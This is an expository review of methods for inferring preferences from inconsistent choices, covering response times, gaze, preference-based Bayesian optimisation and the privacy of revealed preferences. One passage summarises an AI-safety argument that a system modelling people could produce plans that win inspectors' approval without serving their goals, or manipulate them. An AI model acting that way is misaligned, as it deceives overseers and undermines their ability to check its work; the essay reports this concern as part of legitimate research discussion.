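Li and colleagues used the drift-diffusion formulas to derive a fast method for estimating attribute weights. They code each choice as +1 or −1, divide the average choice for each query by the average decision time, and fit the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. They tested the method on simulated people based on participants in three earlier experiments. In each session, the learner had a fixed time budget and then had to name the best option. Adding decision times to the choice data made wrong recommendations less common for all three experiments, and not knowing the reading time made little difference.

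Another learner used only choices and mainly queried near-ties, where each choice is more informative. It did worse than a choice-only learner that didn't favour near-ties. Near-ties take longest to answer, and the learner can only estimate in advance which queries will be near-ties. The drift-diffusion model generated all the simulated answers, so these results show how much response times would help if the model were right, but don't test whether it describes real people.

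*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker assumption. Suppose someone makes three picks, in 4, 7 and 12 seconds. ResponseRank tries to fit utilities that favour the chosen option each time, with the largest gap for the fastest pick and the smallest for the slowest. It uses only the order of the times and compares them only within one person's answers, so differences in reading speed between people don't matter. With only one pick to fit, the method is identical to Bradley–Terry.

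In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry fit to reach the same accuracy. A method that assumed an exact formula for response times and ignored differences in speed between people did worse than the Bradley–Terry fit, which didn't use response times.

Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. Four workers had judged each pair, and their level of agreement was more useful evidence of preference strength. Using it in place of the times raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of such models, by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. The times may have failed because they included the time workers spent rating the answers on several criteria and justifying their choices. A design tool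 should therefore stop timing when the person chooses, before it asks for comments.

### Where the designer looks

Gaze adds information about what someone considers before choosing. In the rotated-bar experiment, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of picking it. One step in the true gap had only a slightly larger effect. Looking may make an option more attractive, but people may also look longer at an option they already intend to pick. A tool that subtracted the effect of gaze from a designer's picks might therefore remove part of a real preference.

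Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, studied choices closer to design queries. Thirty students each made 30 choices between two real mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each of six attributes. Each contract was worse than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The researchers fitted a utility function to most of each student's choices and used it to predict the rest.

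The best model combined picks, response times and gaze, and predicted 82% of the remaining picks correctly, about 11 percentage points more than a model that used picks alone. Adding response times without gaze improved predictions significantly under only one of the three response-time distributions the researchers tried. Each test left only six picks per student to predict, although the researchers repeated the split 20 times.

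The students looked longest at the monthly fee, for 4.4 seconds on average, and least at the initial deposit, for 1.4 seconds. Jiang and colleagues take these averages as a sign of which attributes matter most. Within a single query, however, a long look at an attribute is a sign in their model that the two contracts have similar value on it. Both interpretations may be true, but a tool's designers have to decide which one applies before they can convert gaze time into weights.

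A simpler use of gaze data is to check an attribute, such as lightness, whose fitted weight is near zero. If the eye tracker shows that the designer never looked at the lightness column, there is reason for the tool to point out the column and ask again.

### Other reasons for a slow pick

A slow pick may reflect a long data sheet, an interruption or a tired designer instead of a close decision. In the phone contract study, response times averaged 28.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.7 seconds, and some students were consistently much slower than others. Benkert and colleagues suggest using each person's time on a baseline question to correct for personal speed. This correction doesn't help if a query confuses one person more than another.

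People may also answer faster as they get used to a tool. In the drift-diffusion table, a fall from 10 seconds to 6.9 corresponds to moving from a tie to a βΔ of 2.4. A designer who speeds up by 30% during a session could therefore seem to have strong preferences among the final candidates, even though the real gaps are getting smaller. A tool can reduce this error if its model of response times accounts for each query's length and position in the session.

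A query's complexity can be harder to correct for. In an example that Amos Tversky discussed and Benkert and colleagues cite, people choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar, but may hesitate between Paris and Rome. The first choice is fast because it is simple, even though the options differ very little in value. Likewise, a designer will quickly pick a pump that is slightly more efficient and otherwise identical. The picks already make such a gap look larger than it is, and the quick response times would too, so response times can't correct for this.

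Very hard queries can also produce fast answers, because someone who sees at once that a comparison will be difficult may give up and guess, or fall back on a familiar brand. Xing recommends recording response times to distinguish a true near-tie from a large difference that people fail to resolve. But a designer who never opens page 30, where the important maintenance figures are, is weighing the same evidence as in a true near-tie and may take just as long. A record of which pages the designer opened would help more than response times in telling the two cases apart.

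Response times are therefore most useful for comparing similar queries that one person answers under similar conditions. A tool that logs them may then infer how strongly a designer prefers one option to another, which the picks alone do not show, especially if the designer is consistent. Timing requires no extra questions, so the designer may not know about it. A designer who knew could hide the signal by waiting equally long before every click. Li and colleagues warn of risks to privacy, of manipulation and of bias against people who respond slowly, and they recommend that businesses obtain consent before recording response times.

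## How design tools learn from inconsistent picks

A design tool usually collects picks to find a good design. The search is slow when each pump's scores come from a simulation that runs for hours. Bayesian optimisation, a common method for such problems, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to decide what to simulate next. In the preference-based version, the designer also picks between options, and the tool uses those picks to learn which results are worth looking for.

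The tool can rule out some designs before the designer answers anything. Pump A scores 4 for efficiency and 2 for lightness, while pump D scores 2 for both, so nobody who values the two attributes would choose D over A. A design belongs to the Pareto set if no other available design is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Among pumps A to E, the Pareto set is A, B and C. Real Pareto sets can be very large, and the designer's picks show which part of the set to explore.

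### One round of the search

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses two models. One predicts a design's scores from its dimensions, and the other predicts the designer's utility from those scores. Both are Gaussian processes, flexible curves with an error band that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The utility model assumes Thurstone noise.

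In a simplified round, suppose the tool has simulated pumps A, B and C and assigns a probability of one half to each of two possible sets of weights.

| Pump | Efficiency and lightness | Utility if the weights are 2 and 1 | Utility if the weights are 1 and 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 2 and 5 | 9 | 12 | 10.5 |

If the queries ended now, the tool would recommend C. Lin and colleagues' method queries the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. For A and C, the better pump is worth 10 or 12, an average of 11. The averages for the other two pairs are 10.5 and 9.5, so the tool shows A and C. They prove that if the designer never errs, no other query would raise the expected utility of the recommended design more.

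The designer's true weights are 2 and 1, and with β = 1 they pick A 73% of the time. Someone with weights of 1 and 2 would pick A less than 2% of the time. Picking A therefore raises the probability that the designer's weights are 2 and 1 from 50% to 98%, and the tool now recommends A.

The tool then chooses between simulating pump F, with predicted scores of 5 and 1, and pump G, with predicted scores of 1 and 6. With weights of 2 and 1, F would be worth 11, 1 more than the best pump so far, and G would be no improvement. With weights of 1 and 2, G would be worth 13, also an improvement of 1, and F would be no improvement. The expected improvement is therefore 0.98 for F and 0.02 for G, so the tool simulates F and uses the result to begin the next round.

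In the other 27% of cases, the designer picks C by mistake. The probability of the true weights falls to 21%, and the tool spends hours simulating G, which is worth only 8 to this designer. Later picks can correct the error, but the simulation time is lost.

Before the designer answers, the tool can calculate how much the query should improve its recommendation. A perfectly reliable answer would raise the recommendation's expected utility from 10.5 to 11, and a noisy one would raise it to 10.83. Lin and colleagues prove that noise lowers the expected utility their query rule achieves by at most 0.43λ, where λ is the standard deviation of the random term in each option's utility. In this example the limit is 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 gained from a perfectly reliable answer, so the guarantee is informative only when the noise is fairly small.

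### Two assumptions about mistakes

Researchers who test these tools usually simulate the designer, and they have to decide how the simulated designer errs. One option is a constant error rate, where the designer picks the worse option in, say, 10% of queries, however large the gap. The other is to add noise to the utilities, as in the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models, which makes errors common near a tie and rare elsewhere. The same pick then has different implications:

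| The designer picks | Probability of weights 2 and 1, assuming 10% errors | Probability of weights 2 and 1, assuming Bradley–Terry with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 98% |
| C | 10% | 21% |

With noisy utilities, a pick of A is strong evidence against weights of 1 and 2, because someone with those weights would have to overlook a utility gap of 4 to make it. A pick of C is weaker evidence against weights of 2 and 1, because the gap would be only 1.

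A constant error rate makes the end of a search too easy, because the simulated designer still picks the better of two nearly equal designs 90% of the time, when a real designer would be close to guessing. Wang, Branke and Poloczek reject a constant rate for this reason in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025), and instead add normal noise to the difference in utility between the two designs.

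Lin and colleagues used a constant error rate of 10% in their main experiments, based on pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, who spent about 8 to 13 seconds on each query. Their tool performed well even though it wrongly assumed Thurstone noise. In another version, they added noise to the utilities, and the simulated designers made errors in 3% to 20% of queries, depending on the problem and the method. Their query rules again did at least as well as the alternatives.

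### What happens as the noise increases

*qEUBO* (2023), by Raul Astudillo and colleagues, uses a similar rule for choosing queries and tests it at three noise levels. At these levels, a simulated designer would err in 10%, 20% or 30% of choices between random designs from the top 1%. Every method found worse designs as the noise increased, and the rule's advantage over other methods was largest at the lowest noise level. The Novartis chemists' repeated picks imply an error rate of about 11%, but their molecules differed much more than two designs from the top 1% would.

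Wang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process that models utility with eight neural networks, built so that a better score can never lower the predicted utility. They tested noise with standard deviations of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and the networks found better designs than the Gaussian process at every level. In one problem, about vehicle safety, the utilities spanned only about 0.6. With noise of 0.5, a simulated designer would choose correctly between the best and worst designs only 88% of the time, and between designs whose utilities differed by 0.1, 58% of the time. The Gaussian process did much worse under these conditions, but the networks still found reasonable designs.

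Wang and colleagues attribute this to the built-in rule about better scores, which mistaken picks cannot overturn, however many there are. The problem may also have been unusually easy, because its best design lies at a corner of the permitted range, and Wang and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation tends to explore the edges anyway.

The networks discard much of what the designer's errors reveal about the size of the utility gap between two options. During training, each pick adds a penalty unless the chosen option's utility is higher by a fixed margin. If the designer answered a single query between A and B 100 times, minimising the total penalty would give the same gap whether A won 55 times or 95. This would be a serious fault in a tool for measuring weights, but it matters less in a search for the best design, which depends mainly on the order of the options.

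The simulated designers generally made more errors with the networks than with the Gaussian process, although the networks found better designs. This is probably because the networks reached the strong candidates sooner, so the designers had to compare designs that were closer in quality. A high error rate during a session therefore does not mean that the tool is failing.

In all three papers, the simulated designers had a fixed utility function and made only random errors. The experiments don't show how the tools would handle decoys, overlooked attributes or a designer who favours a familiar brand.

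### Asking only about achievable designs

Knowing how much a designer values a pump that scores 5 for both efficiency and lightness doesn't help a tool find the best pump if no such pump can exist. Lin and colleagues found that methods whose queries covered any combination within the range of each score tended to find worse designs than methods that used the simulations so far to concentrate on plausible designs. The first group did worse because they used too many queries on results that no design could achieve.

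In tests on problems with up to nine scores, the best methods used 75 picks, which would take a person about 15 minutes, and were beaten only by a search that knew the true utility function. Asking for all 75 picks in one session worked about as well as splitting them across three, so the tool wouldn't have to keep interrupting the designer.

Wang and colleagues restrict the tool further and show only designs that it has already simulated, because a designer might be disappointed to learn that a favourite doesn't exist. This restriction made the Gaussian-process version less effective. Hypothetical designs give the tool more freedom to choose a revealing question.

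### From uncertain weights to an uncertain best design

Even for achievable designs, rough weights may be enough. If A, B and C are the only pumps and utility is linear, A is better than C whenever the efficiency weight is more than 1.5 times the lightness weight. B is in the Pareto set but is never the best. The tool therefore only has to learn whether the ratio is above or below 1.5, and estimates of 1.6 and 20 lead to the same recommendation.

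Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*, study how uncertainty about the weights turns into uncertainty about the best design. When the choice is between two designs and the estimated weights have normally distributed errors, the probability that the leading design is really better is

Φ(estimated lead / standard error of the lead)

With estimated weights of 2 and 1, pump A leads pump C by 1. If each weight has an independent standard error of 0.3, the lead has a standard error of 1.08, and there is an 82% probability that A is the better pump. Halving the weights' standard errors raises that probability to 97%.

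Curved objectives behave differently. In a small example from the paper, the designer chooses a single dimension x, and the two objectives to maximise are

f₁ = 1 − x − x²

f₂ = 2 − 3x − x²

Let w be the weight on the second objective and 1 − w the weight on the first. The weighted total is

utility = 1 + w − (1 + 2w)x − x²

Its slope is −(1 + 2w) − 2x, which is zero at x = −0.5 − w. Every change in the weight therefore moves the best design. If the true w is 0.5, these are the results of getting it wrong:

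| Estimated w | Recommended x | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | −1.4 | 0.16 |

The loss is the square of the error in the weights, w. With curved objectives, a tool with slightly wrong weights almost never recommends exactly the right design, but it usually recommends one that is nearly as good.

### The ground-vehicle study

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to a tracked vehicle with six adjustable dimensions. The four objectives were a small rear overhang, a short vehicle, a large area of track in contact with the ground and a tight turning circle. They drew 1,000 sets of positive weights from an assumed distribution centred on equal importance, rather than from a designer's picks, and found the best design for each set.

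In the first version of the problem, all the objectives were linear, so the best design was always at a corner of the permitted region. Only five corners were ever best. The last column of the table follows from the study's formula for the contact area.

| Axle mount inset (inches) | Underbody length (inches) | Share of weight sets for which it was best | Contact area (square inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
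| 15 | 34 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 6 | 34 | 18.6% | 252 |
| 4.5 | 132 | 16.1% | 1,666 |
| 4.5 | 34 | 12.1% | 294 |
| 0 | 132 | 2.7% | 1,792 |

The other four dimensions were the same in all five designs, so an engineer could set them without knowing the weights. But the most frequent winner has no contact with the ground, which the study allows because its constraints require only that the contact area not be negative. Adding a minimum contact area above zero would rule out this design, whereas better estimates of the weights would not.

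In the second version, a different steering system made the turning objective curved, and the best design varied continuously with the weights. Liu and colleagues summarise the results by the average squared distance of the best designs from their mean, after scaling each dimension to a comparable range:

| Assumed weights | Spread with linear objectives | Spread with a curved objective |
|---|---|---|
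| Equal on average, variance 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Equal on average, variance 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| As in the first row, but with turning three times as important | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A linear objective can give an unstable recommendation. In the first row, the weights often fall on different sides of a boundary between corners, so the best design jumps from one corner to another. In the third row, nearly all the weights fall on the same side, so rough estimates are enough. With the curved objective, narrowing the weights reduces the spread almost ninefold, because improving the weights always brings the recommended design closer to the right one.

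The spread measures how far apart the designs are, not how much utility would be lost by choosing the wrong one. At a boundary between two corners, the designs may look completely different and still have the same utility.

### Tools that ask for limits

A tool can ask the designer directly about limits such as the missing minimum contact area. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025), the user gives each objective a hard bound, which a design must meet, and a soft bound, which is a target. In planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer, a clinician might require that at least 90% of the tumour receive the intended dose and aim for 95%. The tool shows a few designs from the Pareto set, the user moves one bound, and the tool updates its estimates and shows new designs.

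The tool treats each stated bound as the true bound plus normally distributed noise. If a clinician first gives a bound of 95% and later 91%, and the tool has little other information, it estimates about 93%. Because the tool assumes a fixed amount of noise, its uncertainty is the same as if the clinician had said 95% both times.

Averaging works if the two answers are noisy versions of one target. Chen and colleagues, however, describe clinicians who lower a target after seeing what is achievable, and in that case the latest answer is the right one. The tool also infers that the user is most interested in designs near the new bound, and uses this to update its estimates of the weights. But a clinician who tightens a safety limit may want to stay well away from it.

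In one test, 21 people recruited online had to find a magazine cover image with a given balance of realism and vivid colour. By the second round, they had come closer to the target by moving bounds than by picking between two images. But they rated moving bounds as more mentally demanding, and each adjustment took 9.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for a pick. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this extra time in simulations, picks did as well as the basic bounds tool on a truss design problem, but much worse on a radiotherapy problem.

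They also asked one expert to plan treatment for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes for each attempt. They scored each plan by dividing its result on each objective by that of the hospital's approved plan, then averaging over the objectives. The expert scored 1.11 with bounds and 0.80 with picks. One person and three cases are weak evidence, but the result suggests that stating a few limits can greatly reduce the number of queries needed when some designs are unacceptable. Chen and colleagues list their tool's reliance on consistent feedback as a limitation.

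### Tools that assume several types of preference

Contradictory picks may also come from priorities that change from day to day, which a tool with a single utility function treats as noise.

Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, model picks as coming from a small number of preference types, each with its own weights. The tool estimates how common each type is and how likely each pick is to have come from each type, while allowing for Thurstone noise within a type. It chooses some queries to identify which type the answers come from and others to refine one type's weights.

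Dubey and colleagues tested the tool on two standard mathematical problems and on 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics plant with seven objectives. In the plant problem, simulated picks came from three types that prioritised profit, the environment or health. In one comparison, the final design fell short of the best possible utility by 0.28, compared with 0.70 for a method that assumed a single utility function. The picks came from several types, which favoured the new tool. When the researchers simulated a designer with only one type, a single-utility method did best. They have not yet tested the tool with real people.

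The tool recommends the design with the highest utility averaged over the types. This assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for each type, which we can't confirm from picks. Averaging may be a reasonable compromise if the types are different people who must share a plant. If the types are one person's priorities in different situations, asking which situation the design is for would be better.

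### How much the tool needs to learn

At the end of Lin and colleagues' procedure, the designer sees the results of every simulation and chooses one. The tool therefore only has to include a good design among those it simulates. For that, it needs any hard limits and the side of each important boundary on which the designer's weights fall, but not the scale of the utilities, the value of impossible designs or the exact order of near-ties.

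Systematic errors also matter only when they change the tool's recommendation. If small grey type makes the two weights look equal, the apparent ratio is 1 to 1, which is below 1.5, so the tool recommends C and the designer loses 1 unit of utility. If the designer overlooks half of the lightness differences, the apparent ratio is 4 to 1, which is just as inaccurate, but the tool still recommends A.

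Expected loss would be a better guide to whether to ask more queries than the spread of the best designs, which Liu and colleagues suggest using. When A has an 82% chance of being better than C, recommending A has an 18% chance of being wrong. But the error would probably be small, and the expected loss is about 0.1, so the designer may reasonably prefer to stop there.

Preferences the tool did not learn may matter in the next project. Suppose a manufacturer introduces pump H, which scores 3 for efficiency and 3.9 for lightness. A is better than H only if the efficiency weight is more than 1.9 times the lightness weight. A tool that stopped collecting choices once they established that the ratio was above 1.5 would have to collect more to compare A with H.

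## Whether noise hides a designer's goals

A designer who uses a tool to find a better pump benefits when the tool learns their priorities, but may not want other observers to learn them. The company that runs the tool can log every pick, and a rival can see which pumps the designer's firm buys. Random error gives the designer little lasting protection, because it averages out over many picks. Systematic error can hide the designer's goals for much longer, but it also hides them from the tool.

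### Reasons for hiding goals

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason. *How to Protect Your Privacy?* (Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues, 2020) describes an investor who divides money among stocks using a private estimate of market conditions. A rival with worse information who sees the portfolio and knows how the investor weighs return against risk can work out which estimates would have made that portfolio the best choice. Similarly, a rival that knows a firm's costs and sees how much extra weight it accepts in a pump for a point of efficiency could estimate the electricity price the firm expects.

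A different reason comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. They want researchers to put more effort into systems that work without "human models", such as models of what people prefer or approve of. Their main argument is that human models make an AI system's work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the plan before building it. A plan that looks good to them is probably good if the system has no model of people, but a system with such a model may have found a plan that appeals to the inspectors more than it serves the city.

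Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a software error could reverse the sign of a system's objective, which would do more harm if the objective was human welfare than if it was solving puzzles. A system that predicts people well is also close to one that can manipulate them. They don't regard these arguments as decisive, because it is hard to get useful work from a system that has no information about what people want. Even an abstract task carries some information about whoever set it. A pump tool's list of attributes, for example, shows that somebody cares about weight.

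### The next pick, the best design and the goals

An observer may want to predict the designer's next pick, find the design that suits the designer best, or learn the designer's goals, meaning the weights the designer would stand by after reading everything and thinking it over. Random and systematic errors affect these three tasks differently.

| What the observer wants | Effect of random error | Effect of systematic error |
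|---|---|---|
| The next pick | Limits accuracy permanently, to 73% for pumps A and B at β = 1 | None, if the error keeps recurring |
| The best design | Delays the answer | Changes the answer if it moves the apparent weights across a boundary |
| The goals | Delays the answer | Can hide them permanently |

Random error permanently hides only the designer's next choice, which is seldom worth keeping secret. The best design is usually the easiest thing to infer, because the observer needs to know only which side of each boundary the designer's weights fall on. With pumps A, B and C, the question is whether efficiency counts for more than 1.5 times as much as lightness.

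A noisier designer delays the observer longer but also chooses worse pumps. If the designer's β fell from 1 to 0.1, they would pick B over A 47.5% of the time instead of 27%.

### How much privacy noisy picks provide

Computer scientists measure this kind of protection with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A randomised procedure is differentially private at level ε if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

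P(output in S, given x) ≤ exp(ε) × P(output in S, given x′)

When ε is small, the output looks nearly the same whichever input produced it. The inputs are usually databases, and two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record.

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, illustrate the idea with randomised response, a survey method that Warner proposed in 1965. Someone who hears a sensitive question flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer yes or no according to the result. A person with the sensitive trait says yes three quarters of the time, and a person without it says yes one quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is log 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from a single yes whether that person has the trait, but researchers can still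 estimate how common the trait is.

To apply the definition to picks, let the input be the designer's utility function, count any two utility functions as neighbours, and let the output be the pick. Suppose the designer follows the Bradley–Terry model and |βΔ| never exceeds some bound B. The probability of either pick then lies between 1/(1 + exp(B)) and 1/(1 + exp(−B)), and the ratio of these limits is

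(1 + exp(B)) / (1 + exp(−B)) = exp(B)

The pick is therefore differentially private with ε = B. At B = 1, one pick can change an observer's odds between two sets of goals by a factor of at most about 2.7.

The same formula appears in privacy software. *Multi-Objective Submodular Maximization with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the exponential mechanism, which selects each item with a probability proportional to

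exp(ε × utility / (2 × sensitivity))

The exponential mechanism is the logit model with β = ε / (2 × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the most that a single change in the private data can alter an item's utility. A privacy engineer therefore deliberately adds the kind of noise that occurs unintentionally in people's choices. *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy* (2021) makes this comparison directly, treating the mechanism as a decision-maker that can use only limited information to depart from its default behaviour, much like the chooser in Matějka and McKay's theory of attention.

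More privacy means worse choices. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proves for the same formula that reducing ε by adding noise raises the limit on the utility the selection can lose. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the whole utility function is secret, so the sensitivity is 1. With 20 pumps, the standard theorem guarantees a pump within 0.5 of the best in 95% of cases only if ε is at least 24. At ε = 1, the limit is 12, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1.

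Privacy also weakens with each pick. If the errors are independent, the probabilities of successive picks multiply, so after n picks the largest possible ratio is exp(nB) and the guarantee is ε = nB. After 50 picks at B = 1, ε is 50, so the odds can change by a factor of up to about 5 × 10²¹.

That is the worst case, but typical picks also reveal a lot. Suppose one set of goals implies βΔ = 1 in every query and another implies βΔ = −1. Each pick moves the log-odds towards the truth by 0.46 on average, so 50 picks move them by 23, or odds of about ten billion to one. Noise hides smaller differences better. If the two sets of goals imply βΔ = 0.1 and βΔ = −0.1, the expected change after 50 picks corresponds to odds of only 1.3 to 1.

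To keep the total ε at 1 over 50 picks, the designer would need B = 0.02. They would then pick the better pump at most 50.5% of the time, so the picks would be almost as useless to the tool as to a spy.

Grining, Klonowski and Sulkowska (2020), in *What Do Our Choices Say About Our Preferences?*, ask whether uncertainty built into a decision can hide preferences. They study an employer who meets candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then accept the first candidate who is better than everyone before. This finds the best candidate about 37% of the time. The outcome is random because of the order of arrival, not because the employer misjudges anyone.

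The randomness hides only small differences in rank. When there are many candidates, the paper's formulas imply that the employer hires the favourite about 2.7 times as often as the second choice, but about 400 times as often as the tenth. Grining and colleagues prove that no strategy can hide ever larger differences in rank and still work well. As the number of candidates grows, either the chance of hiring the best one falls to zero or ε grows without limit.

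### Why a designer can't certify the protection

To rely on the bound B, the designer must know that |βΔ| stays below it in every query, including queries they haven't seen yet. That requires knowing their own β and utility function, which is what they need the tool to find. At β = 1, a single query between pumps A and D, whose utilities differ by 4, exceeds a bound of 1. An observer who controls the queries can also look for ones where the most likely sets of goals imply large utility gaps in opposite directions.

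The errors would also have to be independent. Suppose only the designer's impression of pump A is random, and it lasts all morning. If the designer picks C over A and then A over B, pump C must be better than B, because A's momentary utility lies between theirs. Each pick alone might satisfy the bound, but together they rule out every set of goals that ranks B above C, which no finite ε allows.

How much of a pick is noise also depends on what the observer knows. If the designer seems erratic because they dislike loud pumps, an observer who gets the sound measurements can explain the picks and learn about that dislike. Response times can show how strongly the designer prefers one pump to another when the picks alone leave this uncertain. A respondent in Warner's survey doesn't risk having the noise explained away like this, because they know the coin's probabilities and nobody else sees how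 it lands.

Data from similar designers further reduce the number of answers an observer needs. Suppose the observer knows that βΔ is 1 for two pumps but not which pump the designer prefers. Starting from even odds, the observer needs about six answers on average to be 95% sure. If 90% of similar designers prefer the first pump and this designer does too, the average falls to about two. Unusual tastes give some protection, because if this designer prefers the second pump, the observer has more than a one-in-three chance of wrongly settling on the first.

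Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who takes part in a study that finds smoking causes cancer. The smoker's insurer might then raise their premiums, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker. Likewise, a guarantee about the designer's own picks doesn't prevent inferences about the designer from their colleagues' picks.

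### Goals that stay hidden however many picks people see

Systematic error is the strongest reason to think a designer's goals can stay hidden. A designer misled by small grey type will seem to weight efficiency and lightness equally, however many answers an observer collects. Considering other kinds of error doesn't solve the problem, because without further assumptions the observer can't use picks to separate what a person wants from how the person chooses.

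The designer's own tool makes the same mistake. It predicts the next pick as well as random error allows, but it recommends pump C when A would be better. The designer may even approve, because C looks better on the same screen. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about this kind of failure, in which a system models people's approval well but models what they want poorly. Systematic error therefore doesn't serve Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose, since a system can exploit people's approval without knowing their goals. It also doesn't hinder a rival who only wants to forecast purchases.

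The noise may also stop hiding the designer's goals. An observer who watches the designer choose from a printed catalogue sees choices that the grey type hasn't distorted. If the grey type misleads most people, the observer can measure its effect on volunteers who choose with known weights, then correct for it.

Short sessions protect a designer's goals more dependably. At the Novartis chemists' estimated accuracy, each pick provides at most about half a bit, so 20 picks provide at most about 10 bits. Placing ten weights on a ten-point scale takes 33 bits if every combination is equally likely, so most of the detail stays unknown. But learning whether efficiency matters more than 1.5 times as much as lightness takes only one bit, and that may be all a rival needs. An observer who combines the logs of several sessions can also recover much of the missing detail.

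### Choosing the least revealing option

People can deliberately make choices that hide their goals. *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making* (Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2021) models someone who knows that an onlooker will use their choice to infer how much weight they give to different considerations. For each option, the person works out what the onlooker would believe after seeing it chosen and how uncertain those beliefs would be, measured as entropy. A person who cares only about hiding picks the option that leaves the onlooker most uncertain. Others give up some of that uncertainty for more ordinary utility.

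In their example, a politician votes on three plans for tourism in a region of great natural beauty. The onlookers think the politician's weights for the economy and for nature could each be 0, 1 or 2, and consider all nine combinations equally likely.

| Plan | Economy score | Nature score | Information a vote gives about the weights | Utility if the weights are 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 0.60 bits | 6 |
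| Compromise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.23 bits | 4.5 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 0.60 bits | 3 |

The compromise reveals the least because it is a reasonable choice under many different weights. A politician with weights of 2 and 1 loses 1.5 units of utility by choosing it, but one with equal weights loses nothing. Chorus and colleagues distinguish hiding from deception. A politician who wanted to deceive onlookers into believing that nature mattered more would vote for the third plan and lose 3 units. They also suggest that a wish to hide might partly explain why compromise options are popular.

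They then tested whether people can find the least revealing option. In their game, 62 students played in pairs for ten rounds and took turns in the two roles. One player received a secret rule and picked one of the three options it permitted. The other player, the onlooker, saw the pick and could guess the rule or decline. The first player earned €10 if the onlooker declined and nothing otherwise. The onlooker earned €5 for declining, €10 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The researchers paid each student for two randomly drawn rounds.

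The players chose the least revealing option 59% of the time and the most revealing one 9% of the time, whereas random choice would have picked each 33% of the time. The onlookers guessed in 17% of rounds and were right in 37% of those, so guessing earned them about €3.70 on average, less than declining. In 90% of rounds, the first player chose the option, or one of the options, allowed by the most rules. Choosing this way would have hidden the rule fairly well without any calculation of entropy.

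The game made hiding easy. The players had no preferences of their own to give up, and each rule applied to only one choice, so the onlooker couldn't combine evidence from several rounds. The students were also taking a course on choice modelling. The results show that people can hide a motive without giving anything up, but they don't show how many would accept a worse pump to hide one.

Hiding works less well against an observer who expects it. Chorus and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices by people who had the same weights and gave extra utility to the least revealing option. Ignoring this extra utility biased the estimated weights. An analyst who allowed for it recovered both the weights and the strength of the wish to hide without noticeable bias, although the estimates became less precise as hiding increased. The analyst had to know what the people believed about their onlookers. With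 that knowledge, this kind of hiding only slows the inference, as random error does.

Chorus and colleagues also argue that picking at random is a poor way to hide, because an analyst would confidently conclude that all the weights are zero. But an analyst can infer only the product of β and the weights from the picks, so β could be zero instead. In the politician's case, a random vote loses 1.5 units on average, the same as the compromise, and reveals nothing to an onlooker who knows it is random.

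### When any picks fit any goals

Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, prove that a wish for privacy can make a person's preferences impossible to infer from their choices, even without noise. In their model, a person cares about both the option they choose and the comparisons between options that the choice reveals. For example, someone might read a political blog they like less to keep an observer from learning which one they prefer.

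The proof assumes that this person always prefers to reveal fewer comparisons, and that they rank the options in the same order whatever fixed information the observer receives. These assumptions don't rule out any behaviour. Picking one of k options always reveals k − 1 comparisons, so a preference for revealing fewer never favours one pick over another. Any set of picks is therefore compatible with any ranking of the options. This holds even if the observer designs the queries, and even if the person expects the observer to allow for concealment.

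A designer who prefers pump A but picks B for privacy loses 1 unit of utility if they have to buy B. If they are only answering a tool's question, the loss comes later, when the tool recommends the wrong design.

Cummings and colleagues make some inference possible again by assuming that each revealed comparison has a fixed cost, which the chooser subtracts from the option's utility. Between A and B, picking A is then worth

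utility of A − cost of revealing that A beats B

If the designer picks A over B, but picks B when C is also available, adding C must have reduced A's total by more than B's. The penalty for revealing that A beats C is therefore larger than the penalty for revealing that B beats C. If several choices together imply that a penalty is larger than itself, the model is wrong.

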